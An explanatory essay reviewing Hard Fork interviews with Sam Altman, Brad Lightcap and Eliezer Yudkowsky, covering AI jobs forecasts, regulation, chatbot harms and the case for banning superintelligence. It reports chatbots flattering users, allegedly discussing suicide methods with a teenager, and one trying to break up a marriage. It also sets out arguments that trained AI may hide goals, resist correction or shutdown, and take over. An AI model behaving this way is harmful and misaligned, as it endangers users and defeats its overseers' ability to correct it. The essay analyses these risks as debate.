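Two weeks before the show, Altman had published an essay, "The Gentle Singularity", in which he wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and the takeoff had started. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can escape. Takeoff is the period in which AI becomes rapidly more capable, usually because AI is helping to improve AI. The hosts asked if this meant OpenAI was keeping a superintelligence in the basement.

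Altman said it was not. He meant that anyone could now use a model that would have astonished people five years earlier, when most experts laughed at the idea of working towards AGI, and that everyone had quickly got used to it. He also thought several more years of "extreme progress" were close to certain and would bring models that could do meaningful science and AI research. This is a weaker claim than the essay's. Fast progress in the past and confidence about the future do not show that a takeoff has begun, and he offered no evidence on stage that AI was already speeding up its own development. His forecast about science has done well, however. In the essay, he expected systems that could find new insights in 2026, and in May of that year an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points.

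Lightcap expected daily life to change slowly even if a very powerful system appeared overnight, because people and companies would need time to work it into what they do. He would consider the age of superintelligence to have arrived when one determined person could build a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

Altman was most excited about agents. Most people at the time typed a request into ChatGPT and waited for a reply, but he wanted everyone to have many copies of o3, then OpenAI's best reasoning model, running constantly in the background. They would read a person's email and work messages, identify what needed doing, and have drafts ready by morning. When one of the hosts asked when the model would do his work without being told, Altman said he would want to approve each action first, rather than have o3 start acting for him while he slept.

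One of the hosts then raised a good reason for caution. He used o3 a lot and found that it made things up more than earlier models did. Altman agreed that the problem had got "a little bit worse" between o1 and o3, and said that OpenAI was still learning how to align reasoning models. This understated the increase, since in OpenAI's own system card for o3, the model gave false answers to 33 per cent of a set of questions about people, against 16 per cent for o1. Altman promised that the next version would be much better. When GPT-5 came out that August, Newton wrote in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* that it did seem to hallucinate less.

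### Microsoft, Trump and regulation

Altman answered questions about business more smoothly. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI executives were thinking of accusing Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, of anti-competitive behaviour. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to become a more conventional for-profit company. Altman said he had just had a "super nice call" with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and that the partnership had its tensions but was "wonderfully good" for both sides. One host called this a non-denial denial. The partnership survived, but the companies loosened its terms in April 2026, dropping revenue-sharing payments and ending Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology.

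The executives were just as relaxed about Meta, which was trying to hire their researchers. Asked whether Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, really believed in superintelligence, Lightcap said, "I think he believes he's super intelligent." Within days it emerged that Meta had hired at least four of OpenAI's researchers, including one who had helped build o1.

The audience laughed when Altman said that President Trump "really gets it", but he had not meant it as a joke. He credited Trump with understanding the economic and geopolitical importance of AI and with making it easier to build data centres and power plants. The administration has since backed OpenAI in court. In early September 2026 the Justice Department told Stein that the public benefits of training on news articles "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York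 Times' copyright case* (2026). The Times accused the administration of siding with trillion-dollar companies against the people whose work those companies had taken.

Roose asked what had happened to Altman's enthusiasm for regulation. In May 2023 Altman had urged the Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. By 2025 he favoured a light touch and wanted federal law to override state rules on AI. On stage he said he still wanted some regulation, aimed at the riskiest capabilities, but thought a patchwork of state laws would be a mess. He had become close to "jaded" about whether policymakers could keep up, because he thought the technology would move on if they spent three years writing a detailed law.

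This is a good argument against detailed laws, but it doesn't explain why he gave up on licensing. An agency can change its rules without waiting for Congress, so his 2023 proposal suited a fast-moving technology better than most of the alternatives. His position also had a practical problem, because overriding the states before Congress had passed anything would have left very few rules. A week after the show, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from the Republican budget bill. Congress has been as slow as Altman feared. "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, described three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. One of them, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which is close to what Altman asked for in 2023.

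### Will half of entry-level office jobs disappear?

The hosts then asked the two executives about Amodei's forecast, made four weeks earlier, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 per cent within one to five years. According to Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s CNN interview*, Amodei thought AI could already do much of what junior office workers do, such as summarising documents, turning a pile of sources into a report and writing code, about as well as a smart college student. People still used AI more often to help with their work than to replace it, by 60 per cent to 40, but the gap was closing. He suggested taxing AI companies, which he admitted was not in his economic interest.

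Lightcap replied that OpenAI worked with businesses of every kind and had seen no evidence of them replacing entry-level workers wholesale. He hoped that Amodei, as a scientist, would look at the evidence. He said work had changed before, with agriculture's share of American workers falling from about 40 per cent in 1900 to 2 per cent now. He added that Microsoft Excel probably displaced more jobs than anything else in the twentieth century, but that it would have been silly to panic about it.

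One of the hosts said junior programmers had written to the show after losing their jobs. Altman granted that whole categories of jobs might disappear, faster than in earlier technological changes, and that this would be very painful. But he thought people would always want more. He said some companies that had expected to need fewer programmers now wanted more, because each could produce so much. He also said people in the past would not have considered hosting a podcast a real job. He thought society had too much inertia for half of all jobs to vanish in a few years, even if the technology was ready. He expected entry-level workers to do best because they were the most fluent with the tools. Lightcap said companies worried more about employees who had done the same routine work for 30 years.

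Lightcap's reply does not really answer Amodei's forecast, because Amodei was predicting what more capable models would do, and nobody could have had evidence of that in June 2025. Altman's point about demand is stronger, but even if people want a hundred times as much software, programmers benefit only as long as AI cannot do the additional work, and Amodei expects it to be able to soon. Inertia is the best of the three arguments, and Amodei has partly accepted it, since he now allows one to five years for capable AI to spread through office work.

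The American labour market of late 2026 looks much more like the one OpenAI's executives described. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, HRD America reported in "November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs" (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, which fits what Altman said about inertia.

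However, these figures are a poor test of what is happening to beginners, because a company that no longer needs junior staff can stop hiring them without laying anyone off. Hiring had stalled by November 2026, though AI is only one possible reason. Goldman sees AI hurting jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", an August 2025 study of payroll records by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady. The decline is much smaller than half, but the pattern is the reverse of what Altman and Lightcap said about who would struggle.

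Amodei's five-year period ends in May 2030. Unemployment of 20 per cent at the early end of his range is already ruled out, but the rest of his forecast could still prove right or wrong.

### Chatbots and people in crisis

Near the end, Newton asked about people whom ChatGPT had drawn into conspiracy theories or convinced they were having mystical experiences. That spring, OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users too much. Altman said ChatGPT suggests professional help to people in a crisis and tries to cut off or redirect conversations that are leading users toward conspiratorial or mystical beliefs. He did not want to react as slowly as earlier technology companies had to the psychological effects of their products.

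One of the hosts asked about bluntly warning users that they were talking to ChatGPT and not to God. Altman said the model does tell people things like that, and some then write in to complain that OpenAI has changed it. For users close to a psychotic break, he admitted, "we haven't yet figured out how a warning gets through". This is a real difficulty, because a warning depends on the reader's judgement, which someone in that state may have lost.

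Lightcap wanted to talk about the benefits. He said a man he met while surfing in Costa Rica had cried as he described how ChatGPT saved his marriage by teaching him to talk to his wife. "We're back to even," Roose said, referring to the time the Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, tried to break up his own marriage. Lightcap may well be right that ChatGPT helps many more people than it harms, but saving one person's marriage doesn't help another person who has become delusional.

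Altman expected his own child to have more human friends than AI friends, and said he had been pleasantly surprised by how well most people told the two apart. Six weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5 and abruptly removed GPT-4o. So many users were upset that the company brought it back. Altman told Newton and other reporters over dinner that OpenAI had "screwed some things up" and had not considered how attached some people were to the old model. He said those people were "a very small percentage".

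In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so this was around 560,000 people a week. The company could not say how many of them would have been ill without using ChatGPT.

The lawsuits began that August, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. In November seven more families and users sued, four over suicides and three over delusions or other breakdowns.

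In September OpenAI introduced parental controls, which can alert parents if a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and began passing sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models. It also retrained ChatGPT with advice from more than 170 clinicians, and reported in October that unsatisfactory answers in mental health conversations had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent. These changes mostly avoid the problem Altman described on stage, because they alter what the model says or bring in another person rather than relying on the user to heed a warning.

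## Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2025 and the case for stopping

The three chief executives disagreed about dates and jobs, but all of them intended to build AGI. On 12 September 2025 Roose and Newton interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants all of them to stop. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and had been warning about those risks for about twenty years. His book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out four days after the interview. The interview followed a segment on Apple's new phones in Hard Fork's *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom* (2025), and the show also released it separately.

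Yudkowsky helped create the industry he wants to shut down. He started out trying to build AGI himself, according to Transformer's *Book Review*, and changed course when he realised that such a system could be very hard to control. In 2010 he introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Altman has called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Roose reported both facts in a Times profile of Yudkowsky that month, reprinted as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so Yudkowsky played some part in the origins of all three labs whose chiefs had been on the show.

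For a while Yudkowsky seemed to have given up. On April Fool's Day 2022 he announced a new strategy for MIRI, "death with dignity", on the grounds that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The book was an attempt to persuade the general public instead.

### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Their argument has four steps.

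The first concerns how companies make AI. In Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares discusses the idea that AI systems are "grown not crafted". Engineers write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Nobody chooses what each number does or can yet interpret the finished numbers well enough to tell what the system is aiming for. A programmer can look for the faulty line in an ordinary program that misbehaves, but a model has no such line, so its makers train it further and check whether it behaves better.

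The book's next claim is that training does not reliably produce the goals a model's makers want. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. The book's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food and had children, but it did so by giving them a taste for sweetness and a desire for sex, not a wish to spread their genes. People later invented contraception and sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful might end up with a goal that merely coincided with being helpful during training, and nobody would notice until it had new options. Soares used this analogy on the podcast Clearer Thinking when the host asked why it shouldn't give us hope that ChatGPT and Claude mostly seem to be trying to help.

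The third step relies on two of Yudkowsky's older ideas. Orthogonality is the idea that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so an AI does not automatically become kinder as it becomes smarter. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same strategies, because more energy, more material and freedom from interference help achieve nearly any goal. A superintelligence would therefore kill people without needing to hate them, as a side effect of using the world's resources for its own purposes.

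Finally, nobody gets a second try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first real test of AI safety methods comes with a system that can resist correction, and if it goes wrong, nobody is left to fix them. Researchers can practise on weaker systems, but those cannot take over, so their good behaviour is uncertain evidence of what a much stronger system would do. Yudkowsky was still working on this point in May 2026, when he published a long post called "Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

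Most of the disagreement is about the second and fourth steps. If training reliably gave models the right goals, their power would matter much less. If people could survive a failure and try again, unreliable training would be an ordinary engineering problem. The evolution analogy is also weaker than it looks, because natural selection had no foresight and did not inspect the minds it produced, whereas developers can test a model and retrain it before release. But they mostly test behaviour, and the analogy is a reason not to trust behaviour.

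### What the hosts asked, and what Roose asked elsewhere

According to an automatic summary, the Hard Fork interview spent about 34 minutes on the danger itself and at least another 12 on politics, allies, violence and critics. The summary does not identify which host asked each question, and it gives only the subjects and the general direction of Yudkowsky's replies, not his exact words. By its account, he defended the second and third steps, arguing that nobody knows how to control a system far smarter than people and that it would kill everyone, either on purpose or as a side effect. He treated chatbots that encourage harmful behaviour as evidence that control is already falling behind capability. The summary omits the first and fourth steps, though he may well have covered them.

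According to the summary, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's description of people like Yudkowsky as an apocalypse cult also came up near the end. Yudkowsky replied that such critics have no technical plan for controlling a superintelligence and avoid the technical argument because they would lose it. His reply is a fair challenge to anyone trying to build a superintelligence, but it does not show that no plan could work.

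The other was extreme action against AI companies, including hunger strikes and violent threats. He told listeners that individual violence would not stop a worldwide technology and would make international cooperation harder. He had been less direct when Roose asked him about this for the profile, saying that humanity was more likely to perish from doing too little than too much, and that it would be foolish to avoid discussing the threat because somebody might twist the words.

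Roose had interviewed Yudkowsky several times for the profile, which quotes the answers he gave in those interviews to several other objections. He may have answered differently on the podcast.

Roose asked whether progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might give people better ways to control them. This is a good objection to the first step, because it would matter less that engineers grow models if they could also read them. Yudkowsky said that nothing in the past 25 years had invalidated the theory, and compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. The comparison assumes what Roose was questioning, because nobody has observed what a superintelligence does the way physicists have observed falling rocks.

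Roose also asked whether Yudkowsky should care more about present harms, such as lost jobs and users who become delusional. Yudkowsky accepted that some of these were real, but said it would have been wrong to expect Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, to spend his time on the Radium Girls, factory workers poisoned by radioactive paint. He also agreed that AI could be useful for tutoring and drug discovery, but said these benefits were not worth exterminating all life on Earth.

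That last answer is decisive only for someone who already thinks extinction is very likely. Roose put his own p(doom) at 5 to 10 per cent, which made him, he wrote, "a tame moderate by comparison". Even 5 per cent is an enormous risk to take for better tutors, but at that level the deaths of people waiting for new medicines should at least be weighed against it.

When they first met, Yudkowsky told Roose there was a 99.5 per cent chance that AI would kill him. He now objects to such figures. "Stop making up these numbers," he said, arguing that if the probability is large and the date unknown, people should just deal with it. Hassabis had refused to give the hosts a p(doom) because experts disagree. Yudkowsky has a better reason, which is that 80 per cent and 99 per cent would call for the same response. But people who think the figure is 1 per cent still need to know why he thinks it is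 large.

Asked if he was rooting for any of the companies, Yudkowsky said OpenAI's management was "noticeably worse than the pack" and some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better. He added that none of this made a difference and that the law should treat all the companies the same.

### The treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would stop anyone from building a superintelligence, mainly by controlling chips. The most advanced AI requires large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could track because few companies can make them and they use a great deal of electricity. Their book suggests a very low limit: nobody could run more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods would let people do more with the chips they were allowed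 to keep.

Amodei also wants to control chips, but in order to keep China behind while American companies continue developing AI. Yudkowsky would put the American companies under the same controls. In 2023 he wrote that there could be no exceptions for governments or militaries, and that China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. He was tempted to exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but would have dropped the exemption at once if it complicated the deal.

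The harshest part of the proposal is enforcement. Yudkowsky has said that countries should be willing to bomb the data centres of a rogue state that tries to build superhuman AI in breach of an agreement. Roose rejects this in the profile. Yudkowsky's position does follow from his premise, because if one violation would kill everyone, a treaty is useless unless it prevents every violation. But a government that doubted the premise would risk war, possibly with a nuclear power, to prevent something that might never happen.

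According to the summary of the Hard Fork episode, the hosts and Yudkowsky then discussed whether any of this was politically possible, given the Trump administration's wish to speed AI up and the chipmaker Nvidia's lobbying against limits on sales to China. Yudkowsky drew hope from the fact that leaders have avoided nuclear war, partly because they and their families would die in it too. ChatGPT had already changed public opinion once, and some later shock might do so again. He was willing to work with people who dislike AI for other reasons, but was wary of letting concerns such as jobs replace the aim of preventing extinction. He asked listeners to press their elected representatives for a treaty and advised them to avoid AI companions.

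In the profile, Roose gave a treaty essentially no chance. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT and similar products with no clear sign of doom, and he thought that without an obvious catastrophe, the benefits would seem too plain and the risks too abstract. The lack of an obvious catastrophe is also the weak point in the nuclear comparison, because governments negotiated over nuclear weapons after everybody had seen what one did to a city. Leaders will act out of self-preservation only if they believe a superintelligence would kill them, and Yudkowsky needs them to believe it before there is visible evidence.

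### Critics and replies

The book got a mixed reception. The review in the Times, the hosts' own newspaper, complained that it does not define superintelligence or intelligence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that it defines them on pages 4 and 20, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. Gary Marcus, whom Newton had once used as an example of a sceptic who thinks AI is fake, called the book deeply flawed but found much in it worth heeding, according to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

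The economist Robin Hanson objected that the argument applies too broadly. If nobody can tell from a mind's training what it will want later, we should fear any large change in minds or their circumstances, including changes in our own descendants. He doubted that joy and happiness are rare among possible minds, that we can learn nothing about a mind's later goals from its training, and that people must exert all their influence early. He thought people might instead have a long period to respond to how AI systems behave and reward the good ones.

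Mowshowitz defended the book, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares never made, and don't need, the much stronger claim that training tells us nothing. He also thought rewards would stop mattering once an AI was far enough beyond human ability. He is right about the first point, since the argument works as long as training leaves a gap big enough to be fatal. Hanson's point about a long period of adjustment is harder to dismiss, because if AI improves gradually and many systems of similar strength keep one another in check, people may get some of the retries that the fourth step rules out.

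Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days after the board fired Altman, had a more technical objection. He agreed that the default path is very dangerous, and that pointing a superintelligence at a fixed goal is like setting off a bomb. He proposed giving it goals that are stable but not fixed, though he admitted this would be hard to design.

Yudkowsky replied to this objection himself. He argued that a system with a rule for changing its goals still has a higher-level target, and if its makers get that rule wrong, it will resist correction just as before. If its goals instead change without any consistent rule, the present AI has a reason to stop its future self from wanting something different, and will rewrite itself to be more consistent. This reply depends on a powerful AI noticing and removing its own inconsistencies. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies language models closely,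 told him that evidence from recent years had made it look more feasible to get the higher-level target right, but admitted to not understanding why and called the phenomenon "grace". Neither position justifies much confidence, but Yudkowsky's conclusion requires far more confidence than Janus's.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a start-up that aims to automate work, treated the book as the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom and complained that it lacked evidence. They have an obvious interest in the answer, which they acknowledge by opening with the charge that their work will destroy the world. But the book does rely heavily on analogies and parables. Yudkowsky and Soares can correctly reply that direct evidence of a superintelligence killing everyone would come too late to be useful, but readers still have to judge the analogies.

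A different complaint came from people who share much of the worry. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* argues that slightly different stories about how AI might take over lead to quite different research and policies. Strict limits on small groups of chips make most sense if a dangerous system could appear suddenly and without much hardware. If the danger builds up over years in a few huge data centres, governments could watch those and leave everybody else alone. The columnist Matthew Yglesias recommended the book but was not persuaded by its solutions either. He accepted that building a true superintelligence now would be profoundly dangerous, but doubted that one was about to arrive.

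### A forecast with dates

Yudkowsky's claim does not need a date, unlike the other well-known doom scenario of 2025. In April of that year, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and several colleagues published "AI 2027", a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and then nearly all human work. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they started writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but the whole team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. In September 2025, Kokotajlo was saying that AGI could arrive by 2029, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*.

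Anyone can check a forecast like "AI 2027" as events unfold. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* checked Kokotajlo's 2021 post about the following five years and found him mostly right. However, he expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, when they came in late 2022, and he predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. If AI has not automated most work by 2030, "AI 2027" will look wrong, but this won't count against Yudkowsky's claim, because nobody will have built the kind of AI it is about.

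Yudkowsky used to give dates for his predictions. According to the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), he once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer adds, fairly, that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The failed prediction is a reason to distrust his confidence, but it has little bearing on whether training produces the goals that developers want.

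### The call for a ban since then

In October 2025, a month after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did people with no background in AI, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The statement contained nothing about chips or bombing. In November, MIRI researchers published a draft international agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the scale of training and restrict some research. Yudkowsky continued the campaign in April 2026 with a post called "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction".

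Kokotajlo's group has moved from forecasting towards proposing something similar. In July 2026 he discussed its new scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", with Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published a summary of the interview. He described the scenario, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, as a proposal rather than a prediction. Governments might find a slowdown easier to accept than a halt, since they would not have to give up AI's benefits permanently.

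Yudkowsky told Roose that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". No such treaty exists. The nearest thing in Congress, Schiff's bill on approving new models, is a form of licensing, not a ban. Anthropic chose to delay its next model by six weeks, which is also far short of what Yudkowsky wants.
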